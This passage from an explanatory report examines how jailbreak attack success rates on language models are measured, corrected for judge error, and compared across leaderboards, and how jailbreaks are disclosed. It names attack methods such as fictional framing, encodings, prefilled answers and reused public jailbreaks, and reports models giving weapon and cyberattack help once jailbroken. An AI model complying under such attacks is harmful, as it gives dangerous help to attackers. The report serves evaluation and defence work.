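This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5 for model A and (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5 for model B. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on using an imperfect test to estimate how common something is.

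The correction needs separate error rates for each model. Suppose the tester measures the judge on equal numbers of responses from both models and uses the average rates, a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23. The corrected rates are then 38% for model A and 62% for model B, and the correction has widened the gap between two equally safe models from 14 points to 23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing error rates across models assumes that the judge behaves the same way on each.

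The same paper warns that the corrected ASR becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close together. For Qwen2.5-7B in Gao's test, they differ by only about 0.165, so a one-point error in the measured ASR becomes a six-point error in the corrected one. If the two rates are equal, the judge's verdicts contain no information about the true rate.

The error rates are often uncertain because they come from small samples. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* checked a GPT-4 judge on 100 responses and reported that it missed 13.2% of the harmful ones. That is five out of 38, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 27%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for including this uncertainty in the interval for the corrected rate.

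The choice of sample matters as well as its size. Timm and colleagues split two-thirds of their sample evenly between responses the judge had flagged and responses it hadn't. If the judge flags fewer than half of the responses in a real test, such a sample contains too few missed successes, and the miss rate will look too low unless the tester reweights the results. They also had people re-examine only the cases where the judge and the first label disagreed, which could correct some labels in the judge's favour but could not uncover mistakes that the judge and the labeller shared.

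### False successes over many tries

Small errors matter much more when an attack gets many tries at each request. Suppose a model never complies, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses. With one try per request, the expected ASR is 1%. With 100 independent tries, the formula for repeated tries gives:

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

The test counts the attack as successful on nearly two-thirds of the requests, even though the model is perfectly safe. With a false positive rate of 2.3%, which Timm and colleagues measured for their judge, the figure would be 90%.

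A judge's errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If it repeats the same mistake on only a few requests, the reported attack success rate will rise much less than it would with independent errors. Nobody can tell which is the case without reading some of the flagged responses.

When the real success rate is low, there are usually few enough flagged responses for a person to read. In a test with 100 requests and 100 tries each, a judge with a 1% error rate would wrongly flag about 100 of the 10,000 responses. The tester should collect all the tries before the review, or continue the series after a person rejects a flagged response, because stopping at the first flag could miss a real success later on.

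### Multiplying by precision

Gao recommends a simpler correction for judges that flag too much, which is to multiply the reported ASR by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier, this turns 53% into 44%, close to the true 45%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it turns 8.4% into 7.9%, which is slightly further from the truth. Gao acknowledges that the correction doesn't fix low recall. The reason is that multiplying by precision removes false successes but doesn't add back the real ones that the judge missed:

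reported ASR × precision = recall × a

Dividing by recall as well would recover *a* exactly on the responses used to measure the judge. On other responses, it can still give the wrong rate, because precision depends on how often the attack really succeeds. In Gao's test, the HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless responses. If its TPR and FPR stayed the same on a safer model with a true success rate of 5%, the measured ASR would be 20% and the precision 24%. A tester who multiplied that ASR by the old precision of 0.835 would get 17%, more than three times the true rate, while the formula that uses TPR and FPR would still give 5%.

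In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) multiplied attack success rates by the judge's precision to argue that many published rates are badly inflated. They ran attacks on four open models with 100 requests from HarmBench and collected 6,642 human labels. They tested four judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each pairing of model and attack. The judges did little better than guessing. On plain requests to Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but ranked last after the correction.

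These results come from an unusually hard sample. To save money, Schwinn and colleagues had people label only the responses that StrongREJECT's trained classifier had flagged as harmful. This left out nearly all the plain refusals, which most judges recognise. The classifier had misjudged every harmless response in the sample, and other judges are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

Suppose a test produces 1,000 responses, of which 900 are obvious refusals and the first judge flags the other 100. A second judge that classifies every refusal correctly but gets only half of the flagged responses right would be 50% accurate on the labelled sample of flagged responses and 95% accurate overall. The 50% figure matters because the disputed responses largely determine the reported ASR, but it understates the judge's accuracy across all the responses.

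The paper also appears to have swapped two percentages. It reports 1,437 harmful responses (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%) in the labelled sample, but 1,437 is 22% of the total of 6,642. The counts are probably right, because the paper says that the number of responses falls as the harm score rises, which fits a mostly harmless sample.

On that reading, only about one in five of the responses that StrongREJECT's classifier flagged were actually harmful. Labelling only flagged responses is a sound way to measure the precision of the judge that flagged them, so this low precision is stronger evidence of a problem than the near-chance accuracy of the other judges. It also shows that a judge that does well on one set of responses may do badly on another, because in Souly and colleagues' own test the same classifier's scores were on average almost the same as people's.

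Best-of-N's fall to last place is less certain. Schwinn and colleagues labelled only flagged responses, so their correction can't account for harm that the judge missed, and it may have missed more with some attacks than with others. The correction also treats each request as having only one flagged response, but Best-of-N can make up to 10,000 tries and may produce many. If 22% of flagged responses are real successes and the errors are independent, a request with ten flagged responses has a 92% chance of including at least one real success, but multiplying by precision would count it as 22%. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

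Adding more automatic judges does not reliably replace human checks. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their judges nearly always agreed but were consistently wrong. They also propose testing only on the 41 requests that judges handled best, which raised the judges' average accuracy from 57% to 70%. They used the same labels to choose the requests and measure the improvement, which probably accounts for some of the gain. A test limited to requests that are easy to judge would also leave out harms that are hard to recognise, such as subtle propaganda.

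## What a score on a fixed collection says about a model

Suppose Larkspur 2, the invented detective-novel model, keeps the culprit's name secret against all 100 attack prompts in a stored collection. Its developer could cite that result in support of three claims:

- Larkspur 2 resists these 100 prompts.
- It resists the attack methods behind them.
- It resists a determined attacker.

The test is enough to establish the first claim for one version of the model with one set of settings, provided the judge is reliable.

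Testing the second claim requires new prompts. A method such as the bedtime story can produce any number of prompts, and the stored ones are often the oldest and best known. If a tester writes 100 new bedtime stories and Larkspur 2 resists them all, the 95% Wilson interval for the method's one-shot rate runs from zero to about 4%, but only for stories like the ones this tester writes.

No sample of prompts, however large, can establish the third claim, because a determined attacker doesn't choose prompts at random. They try several methods, drop the ones that fail and adjust the ones that nearly work. The relevant measure is the success rate of the best attack they can find in the time they have. The evidence has to come from people or programs that tried hard to break this particular model, with a record of how hard they tried.

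Bad results are easier to interpret. If 40 of the 100 stored prompts work, all three claims fail, since a determined attacker could look the prompts up. A fixed collection can therefore provide much stronger evidence that a model is weak than that it is strong.

### How stored prompts age

Shen and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of ageing. They retested JailbreakHub's prompts on three dated snapshots of GPT-3.5, using 55 prompts from the 11 largest groups of similar jailbreaks and 129 from smaller groups.

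| Version of GPT-3.5 | No attack | 55 prompts, average | 55 prompts, best | 129 prompts, average | 129 prompts, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

By November, 39 of the 55 jailbreak prompts (71%) had success rates below 10%, but the model answered requests without a jailbreak prompt as often as before. Adding a jailbreak prompt now made the model less likely to answer. The rate for requests without one was high partly because they covered subjects such as legal and financial advice.

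Shen and colleagues then combined the failed jailbreak prompts with harmless questions, such as a simple sum, and GPT-3.5 refused those too. They suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard, which was evidently reacting to the jailbreak text and not to the question. Scored on these prompts alone, the model would have seemed far safer in November than in June, even though it hadn't changed on plain requests.

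The safeguard was also easy to evade by rewording the prompts. Shen and colleagues did this with software, using paraphrases, translation and random typing errors. The success rate of the best prompt rose from 47.7% to between 51.7% and 85.7%, depending on the method. Some of that gain may come from extra tries, because it usually took two or three rewordings to exceed 47.7%.

The average prompt recovered much less, with its success rate rising from 10.3% to at most 38.8%, still below the no-attack rate. So the safeguard kept some of its effect, and only the better prompts were worth rewording.

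Developers do not always patch public attacks. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes tests that FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model refused every plain request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. The testers then tried a jailbreak shared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked on every request without changes, and using it took about 15 minutes.

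Developers can patch their models against prompts that are public, so a model's score on a public collection partly measures how diligently its developer does this. Struppek and colleagues point out that a developer can't fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak that works on those copies may go on working indefinitely.

An older collection could easily have missed this weakness. Ubicloud, a cloud-computing company, gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 93.5 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks, using two 2023 attacks from JailbreakBench, PAIR and GCG. The other three models in its comparison scored 99.5 or 100, so the test did little to distinguish them.

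#### Prompts in training data

Developers may deliberately train a model on published attack prompts, or the prompts may end up in its training data because they were posted on public websites. Either way, the model's score can change for reasons that have little to do with its resistance to new attacks.

A tester can look for this effect by writing new prompts with the same methods. If 5% of the stored bedtime stories work on Larkspur 2 but 30% of new ones do, the stored collection makes the model look much safer than it is. The developer then can't make the second claim, although the tester can't tell from the gap whether it comes from training, a filter or better-written prompts.

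When Timm and colleagues built FAR.AI's leaderboard, they expected developers to have patched their models against widely shared prompts, so they mostly wrote new prompts based on the same ideas. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, another public leaderboard, keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This protection is incomplete because a company that hosts its own model receives every prompt that testers send, and outsiders have to trust it not to train on them.

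#### Products that change under the same name

The model being tested can change, as well as the prompts. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, according to F5 (2026), a security company, the US Commerce Department suspended access to it because Amazon researchers had demonstrated a jailbreak. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after the jailbreak had been addressed.

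FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July. A test on 10 June would have covered a model with the same name but different safeguards. The change in safeguards made the news, but a company can also adjust a filter without telling anyone. Shen and colleagues could compare three versions of GPT-3.5 only because OpenAI had kept dated copies available.

### What an average hides

Even a recent score may combine very different results. Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 published attacks and ran all of them on ten models, with the same requests and the same judge. The table shows the results for three of the models.

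| Target | Average ASR | Lowest | Highest | Attacks that never worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% | 50% | 100% | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% | 94% | 6 of 30 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 0% | 82% | 15 of 30 |

The 29.5% average for GPT-5.1 is the success rate of an attacker who picks one of the 30 attacks at random. An attacker who knows which one works best on GPT-5.1 would succeed 94% of the time. Judging by the averages, GPT-OSS-120B seems about three times as resistant as GPT-5.1, but the best attack on it still succeeds 82% of the time.

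The average also depends on which attacks the researchers included. Leaving out the two strongest attacks on GPT-5.1, which are variants of one method, would lower its average from 29.5% to 25.0%. Attacks that express the request as code or another formal structure averaged 65.2% on GPT-5.1, while attacks that hide the request averaged 26.0%. Only three of the 30 attacks are of the first kind and 11 are of the second, so a more even mixture would probably have raised GPT-5.1's average.

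The same change would have improved GPT-OSS-120B's average, because formal attacks succeeded on it only 2.1% of the time. The two most successful attacks were one that makes the model reconstruct a hidden request step by step (82%) and one that presents the request as part of a crime report (51.1%). A developer who saw only the 9.1% average would have no reason to look for either weakness.

The attacks' age also affects the scores in this table. For 28 of the 30 attacks, Fang and colleagues tried to reproduce a result published for GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Some attacks did badly on newer models, on which their inventors had never tested them. Fang and colleagues' version of TAP, which revises its prompts based on the target's replies, succeeded on 86% of requests with GPT-4o but on none with GPT-5.1. Someone attacking GPT-5.1 today would go on to try other methods.

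A more informative report would give the best single attack's success rate beside the average, and the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded. That share can't be lower than the best attack's rate, and may be much higher if different attacks succeed on different requests. Fang and colleagues' software records the result for each request, so anyone who runs it can calculate the share.

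### Testing with an attacker who adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by researchers from several AI companies and universities, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The reported attack success rates for most of them had been near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the 12. The original tests had mostly used stored prompts or attack software not adapted to the defence.

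FAR.AI's leaderboard shows that even a little human judgement can make a big difference. Timm and colleagues began with 67 building blocks, such as fictional settings, false claims of authority and encodings. Software combined these at random to make 1,000 attacks. An experienced tester then made another 500 by choosing combinations that tend to work. The table shows how many attacks met the 75% standard for a universal jailbreak.

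| Target | Random attacks | Expert's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (2%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |

The expert's attacks were about 12 times as likely as the random ones to be universal on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert hadn't tailored them to any of the models, so even the expert's results come from a fixed collection. An attacker who adjusted to Gemini's replies would probably do better.

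The zeros are harder to interpret because, with no successes in 1,000 random attacks, the true share of successful attacks could still be as high as about 0.4%. Timm and colleagues calculate that their building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations. If the random attacks fairly represent those combinations, several hundred thousand of them could be universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 even though the test found none.

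AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. This is consistent with the leaderboard, because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that repeatedly query a target and adapt to its answers. They accept that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, but running a separate search for every request and model would have cost too much.

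#### The case for fixed tests

Besides costing less than an adaptive test, a fixed test gives every model the same prompts, and other people can repeat it. The results of an adaptive test depend on the attacker's skill, patience and luck, so two models may get different results because one of them faced a better attacker.

A score on a fixed collection may rank weak models quite well. Timm and colleagues compared the success rates of random and expert attacks on Grok and Gemini in five subjects each. The rank correlation across these ten results was 0.93, so the random search found much the same weak points as the expert. The finding can't extend to the two strongest models, because neither kind of attack produced a universal jailbreak against them.

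A sensible compromise is to run the fixed collection first and save adaptive testing for models that pass, since there is little point in paying an expert to spend a week on a model that fails in 15 minutes. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) describes such a model. It complied with 0.3% of plain requests, but with up to 99.4% once the testers supplied the same short opening for each answer.

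Adaptive results are easier to compare when testers report the effort involved. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker estimates that it took about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological requests. Struppek and colleagues put the effort behind their three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro at about 15, 45 and 150 minutes. Different people did the work, with different goals, so the ratio between these times means little, but the times give a rough idea of the kind of attacker each model could stop.

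The speaker said that every system remained vulnerable, and that resistance varied greatly with the subject, the company and the attacker's access. Resistance improved because companies invested in safeguards, not because models became more capable. Testers therefore can't assume that a newer or more capable model is harder to break.

### The scoreboards of late 2026

Several organisations now publish scores for many models at once. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the newest of these, the Safety Index, on 1 December. MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark is now at version 1.0. The two count different things, and neither counts the same things as the Gray Swan or FAR.AI scoreboards.

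| Scoreboard | What the score measures | Test material |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's tracker | Chance that a jailbreak works within one attempt | Private items |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak | 1,500 fixed combinations of mostly public techniques |
| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Refusal of harmful requests, balanced against answers to harmless ones | Four public tests and one of its own |
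| MLCommons benchmark | Safety of responses with and without an attack | Attack prompts that it withholds |

#### The chance of a break

Gray Swan has scored 54 models on requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. These are its results for three models released in November 2026:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
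| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These low rates are for a single attempt. Even at 1.4%, 50 independent attempts have about a 50% chance of producing at least one success.

Gray Swan gets its attacks from public contests. If a new model is tested on attacks that contestants wrote for older models, its score will probably overstate its robustness at first, as GPT-5.1's score on the older attacks did. The contests give a more direct measure, because people attack the current models. In the contest held from 16 to 27 November, break rates ranged from 0.3% per attempt for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates aren't comparable with the ones in the table, because contest attempts include messages from players who were only exploring.

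#### The cost of a break

FAR.AI's figures from July 2026 put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts it at more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Unlike the other two figures, the $14,000 is a statistical estimate of the least an attacker would probably have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for either model, if one exists. The search found none, and a longer search that also found none would raise the estimate without making the models safer. All the costs assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes them as a measure of difficulty, not a market price.

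A single price also doesn't show how results differ between subjects. A jailbreak that was universal in cybersecurity alone cost only $24 for Grok 4.5. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal in biology on the previous version, Grok 4.3, but none of them was universal in biology on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

#### Refusing and answering

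Unlike the first two scoreboards, the Safety Index penalises over-refusal. It averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, giving more weight to the first.

Suppose refusing harmful requests counts for two-thirds of a model's score and answering harmless ones counts for the rest. A model that refuses every harmful request and answers 70% of the harmless ones scores 90. So does a model that refuses 90% of the harmful requests and answers 90% of the harmless ones. A company worried about weapons would much prefer the first, while one running a general help desk might prefer the second. Buyers therefore need to see both rates as well as the combined score.

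Artificial Analysis limits its index to harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out subjects such as bias, where the right response is a matter of judgement. It tests private models through their developers' own services, but runs open models itself without safety filters. An attacker can download an open model and run it the same way, but a business that uses one behind a good filter may be safer than the score suggests.

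#### Grades without names

*AILuminate Security*, by Goel, Parrish and colleagues, introduced version 0.5 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, which graded 39 systems by comparison with a reference system. Three received "Very Good" for safety without an attack, but none received better than "Good" for resisting jailbreaks. MLCommons removed the systems' names from the results.

No system did better under attack than without one, whereas three of the five larger models did in version 1.0, described earlier. The two versions tested different models, so the change doesn't show that models in general have improved. The anonymous grades describe the state of the industry and may be easier for companies to accept, but they can't help anyone choose a model.

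#### Who runs them

Most of these organisations have ties to companies whose models they test. Several of those companies have sponsored Gray Swan's contests. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, worked with OpenAI to test GPT-5 and improve its safeguards, according to FAR.AI's post *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. Artificial Analysis worked with NVIDIA and Microsoft, which also make models, to develop the list of risks behind its index. Gray Swan is another of its partners.

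None of this shows that the scores are biased. Testers often need a developer's cooperation to test a model properly, and developers have an interest in finding weaknesses before someone else does. Still, because of these ties, agreement between unconnected testers is stronger evidence than agreement between partners.

#### Whether the rankings agree

Different organizations' security rankings roughly agree on which models are strongest and weakest. In August 2026, F5 (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last. In July, FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and more for Grok 4.5 than for any other model it tested. FAR.AI also rated OpenAI's model above Google's, as did Gray Swan in November. But the models had changed by then, so that agreement is evidence about the two companies more than about any particular model.

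There is much less agreement on how safe a model is. One public prompt broke DeepSeek V4 Pro every time, although Ubicloud gave the model a seemingly good score of 93.5. Small differences in rank are also not very reliable. On biological requests, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are 0.4 percentage points apart, and a few different verdicts or a slightly different mixture of attacks could easily reverse their order.

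### What developers report about their own models

Companies usually publish the results of their own safety tests in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. FAR.AI complains in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that companies describe their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with the previous version. This can show improvement, but not how the model compares with a competitor's.

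A buyer can't compare two companies that report scores on different tests, even if both scores are above 99%. FAR.AI has an interest in making this criticism because it offers an alternative, but the criticism is fair.

A developer comparing a model with its predecessor can use the same requests, settings and judge for both, which removes many of the differences that make published success rates hard to compare. The comparison can still mislead if the developer chose the prompts because they succeeded against the older model.

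Suppose Larkspur 2 and its successor, Larkspur 3, each fail on a random 10% of prompts. The developer collects 100 prompts that broke Larkspur 2 and tries them on Larkspur 3. About ten work. The success rate seems to have dropped from 100% to 10%, although the two models are equally easy to break. The developer could avoid this by choosing the prompts before testing either model, or by adding an equal number that broke Larkspur 3.

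Developers can also report things outsiders can't easily measure. They can test a model with its filters on and off, which shows how much of the resistance comes from the model itself and how much from the filters, and they can give hired attackers more access than ordinary users get. A system card that includes such tests should give the same details as a good catalogue entry, and also state which filters were active and how many hours the attackers spent.

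A system card should also say whether it reports a success rate from before or after the developer made fixes, and whether anyone tried new attacks on the repaired model. FAR.AI's tests of GPT-5, along with its separate work on persuasion, led OpenAI and Google to make fixes. A success rate measured before such fixes describes a model that users may never have had. One measured afterwards with the same attacks mainly shows that the fixes worked on those attacks.

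## Deciding what to publish and whom to tell

Anyone who compiles a collection of attacks has to decide how much of it to reveal, just as developers do with their own testing. The compiler can publish everything, hold back the dangerous parts, or give the affected companies time to respond before publishing. They can also share different parts of the collection with different people.

### Five ways to release a collection

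| Release | Can others check the result? | Help to defenders | Help to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Yes, in full | Full text for training and testing filters | Ready-made prompts, often with a guide to which ones work |
| Requests or code, without attack prompts | In part, but they must rebuild the attacks | Tests of plain refusals | Little, unless the method is easy to rebuild |
| Access on application | Yes, if approved | Full text for approved teams | Little, unless a copy leaks |
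| Totals only | No | A rough idea of where models are weak | Almost none |
| Developer first, public later | Only after a delay | A head start for the developer | Depends on what comes out and whether the fix works |

Shen and colleagues released JailbreakHub in full, putting their code and an anonymised dataset online. They reported their findings to OpenAI, ZhipuAI, Databricks, LMSYS and FlowGPT. Only LMSYS had acknowledged the report by the time they submitted the paper, although they mention that FlowGPT's security team was investigating.

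JailbreakBench's public repository also contains attack prompts, but these were generated by attack methods. The repository lets anyone test a new defence on the same prompts that broke an older system. An attacker probably couldn't have found many of these prompts on a forum, unlike JailbreakHub's, which were already circulating among users.

A compiler can also publish the method without the harmful text, as Gao did after testing judges. Gao's code downloads HarmBench's data from the original source, and the paper gives only totals for the human checks. Other researchers can rerun the judges but can't see how the two annotators labelled each of the 80 responses. A list of item numbers and labels would probably have shown them this without releasing any harmful text.

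MLCommons withholds the attack prompts in its jailbreak benchmark but lets approved reviewers see the evidence. The drawback is that someone has to decide whom to approve. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty with AI companies' programmes for outside researchers, where applicants without contacts at the company may never get a reply.

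Gray Swan keeps its test items private and publishes the scores. Readers can reuse the charts and the data behind them, but they can't check whether the requests were harmful or whether the verdicts were correct.

Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, normally tells the developer about a serious weakness before making it public, according to its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of August 2026. It then waits at most 60 days to publish, unless the two agree on a longer delay and the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem. When it does publish, Transluce may withhold some of the attack text to check whether the developer fixed the weakness or only blocked the published examples.

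The 60-day rule covers what Transluce calls security vulnerabilities in public systems, including universal jailbreaks and weaknesses related to cyberattacks or biological weapons. Transluce decides case by case on problems such as hate speech or bad mental-health responses, considering whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make one in time, and whether the public would be safer knowing. Publishing such a flaw may help people choose a safer product without helping attackers much.

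### Does publication lead to fixes or to misuse?

People who favour publishing adversarial prompts argue that it lets others check results and lets defenders train on the attacks, and that attackers often already have the prompts.

The argument that publishing a collection lets others check it is well supported. Chouldechova and colleagues showed that some "harmful" requests in a widely used set were harmless, which they could do only because its compilers had published the requests and sample responses. They didn't need the attack prompts. Anyone checking a judge's verdicts needs the responses, which can be more dangerous than the prompts because they may contain the forbidden information.

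There is less evidence that publication leads to fixes. Most of JailbreakHub's prompts stopped working reliably on GPT-3.5 in November 2023, but the researchers' report may not have caused the change. OpenAI could have found the same prompts on forums, where one of the most effective had been available for more than 240 days. DeepSeek could also have found the public jailbreak for its V3.2 model, but that jailbreak still worked on V4-Pro.

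Developers may also need fewer examples than a full release provides. Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave point out in AI Frontiers that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples. The compiler of a collection could send those few to a developer privately.

Attackers can find most scraped prompts themselves, but not the ones that specialists report privately to companies. Even a scraped collection can save them work if it includes success rates. Yu and colleagues tested 448 forum prompts, and only four did well across three models. An attacker could use a published ranking to identify those four.

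The arguments against publication are that it makes misuse easier, makes the collection go out of date sooner, and exposes other models with the same weakness. The DeepSeek test supports the first argument, since using the public jailbreak took about 15 minutes. AI Frontiers also cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. These cases show that jailbreaks are dangerous, but they don't show that publishing research contributed to the danger, because the article doesn't trace either group's methods to a research collection.

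Withholding the code offers limited protection if the paper explains the method. Fang and colleagues used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks, eight of which had no public code. To keep a method from attackers, the people compiling a collection would have to leave out the details needed to rebuild it, which would also prevent other researchers from checking it.

Similar systems often share a flaw, but Longpre and Appel (2025) warn in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that researchers often tell only one of the affected companies. If a tester publishes the flaw after that company has fixed its model, users of the other models may be at greater risk than before.

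Companies have fixed flaws quickly after private reports, at least when the testers had official standing. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the US government's AI institute, CAISI, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI's attack combined ordinary software flaws with hijacking of the agent, and ordinary flaws are usually easier to repair. The UK's AI Security Institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's biological safeguards, which led to changes in products, enforcement and the training of filters. Its testers had access that the public doesn't get.

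Other testers may get only an automated reply, as Barton-Cooper did after emailing xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak in October 2025. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon.

Reporting a serious jailbreak can also lead to government action, not just a fix by engineers, as happened with Claude Fable 5. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), when Anthropic didn't immediately fix the problem and disable access, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic then withdrew it from the public entirely.

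### Why jailbreaks don't fit the usual system for software bugs

In ordinary software security, a researcher reports a bug privately, the company writes a patch, and the researcher publishes the details after an agreed delay. This works best when one company owns the faulty code and can fix it. Many AI companies don't accept that a jailbreak is a bug of this kind.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 companies that make AI products. They found no way to report a vulnerability to 36% of them, and only 18% mentioned AI problems in their policies. The table shows how many policies explicitly accepted or excluded certain problems.

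| Type of problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Extraction of the model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by the model | 1 | 6 |

Some attacks meet the definitions of both jailbreaking and prompt injection, and the term a tester chooses could affect whether a company considers the report. It is therefore safer to describe what the attack did and whom it could harm.

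Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent completely. The first reason makes sense if security means protecting one user from another, but it makes much less sense for a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon, because the victims may never have used the product.

OpenAI also argued that such problems can't be fixed directly. A developer can retrain a model or add a filter, but another wording may still work, and retraining can change the model's behaviour elsewhere. A partial fix can still make an attack harder, though, so the lack of a direct fix is a weak reason for refusing reports.

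There may also be several companies to tell. If a shop builds its support bot on another company's model, the weakness could be in the model, the shop's instructions or a filter from a third company. An outsider may not know which model the shop uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies in the shop's position either forward reports or disclose their suppliers.

Software bugs often receive a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. Deciding what one number should cover is harder for a jailbreak. Versions of a prompt that differ only in the narrator's name are presumably one flaw, but a translation might get past a filter that stops all of them.

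Severity is also hard to compare. After the Fable 5 incident, Anthropic acknowledged that there was no agreed framework for rating it and proposed one for cyberattacks. Its levels run from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Quartz (2026) lists the four measures that determine the level: how much the jailbreak increases an attacker's capability, how broad the increase is, how easily someone could use the jailbreak in an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Publishing a jailbreak makes it easier to discover, so it could raise the severity.

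Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies working with Anthropic on a common scale for scoring failures. The scale would make reports easier to compare, but companies would still have an incentive to give their own failures low scores. AI Frontiers therefore recommends letting testers appeal to an independent expert.

### One report for every affected company

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with 34 authors, set out the most detailed plan for shared reporting. As Longpre and Appel summarise it, the plan includes a standard report form, legal protection for testers, rewards for finding a wide range of flaws, and a central organisation to pass reports on.

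The form would identify the system, the time of the test, the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it violates. For harmful outputs, it would also state how often they occur. A good catalogue entry already contains most of this. The tester of Larkspur 2, the invented detective-novel model, could report the model's version, the rule against revealing endings, the bedtime-story template, and the template's success on four of ten novels with one attempt each. If the template also worked on a competitor's model, the central organisation would inform both companies.

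Some of the authors have since helped build a version of this system. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduced FLARE-AI, free software that sends one report to several recipients. At its launch in July, it was still a demonstration and delivered reports to only a few organisations. The accompanying paper, *FLARE-AI* (2026), audited 12 existing reporting systems and found that people often didn't know what to report or where.

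One recipient is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the centre's experts will review reports from FLARE-AI, arrange disclosure where appropriate, and be able to issue CVE numbers. The CVE numbers could solve part of the identifier problem, but fixes still depend on AI companies cooperating.

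Developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have a separate agreement to share information about weaknesses. AI Frontiers calls for the forum to publish how much its members use the agreement, because outsiders can't currently tell.

### What companies accept and pay for

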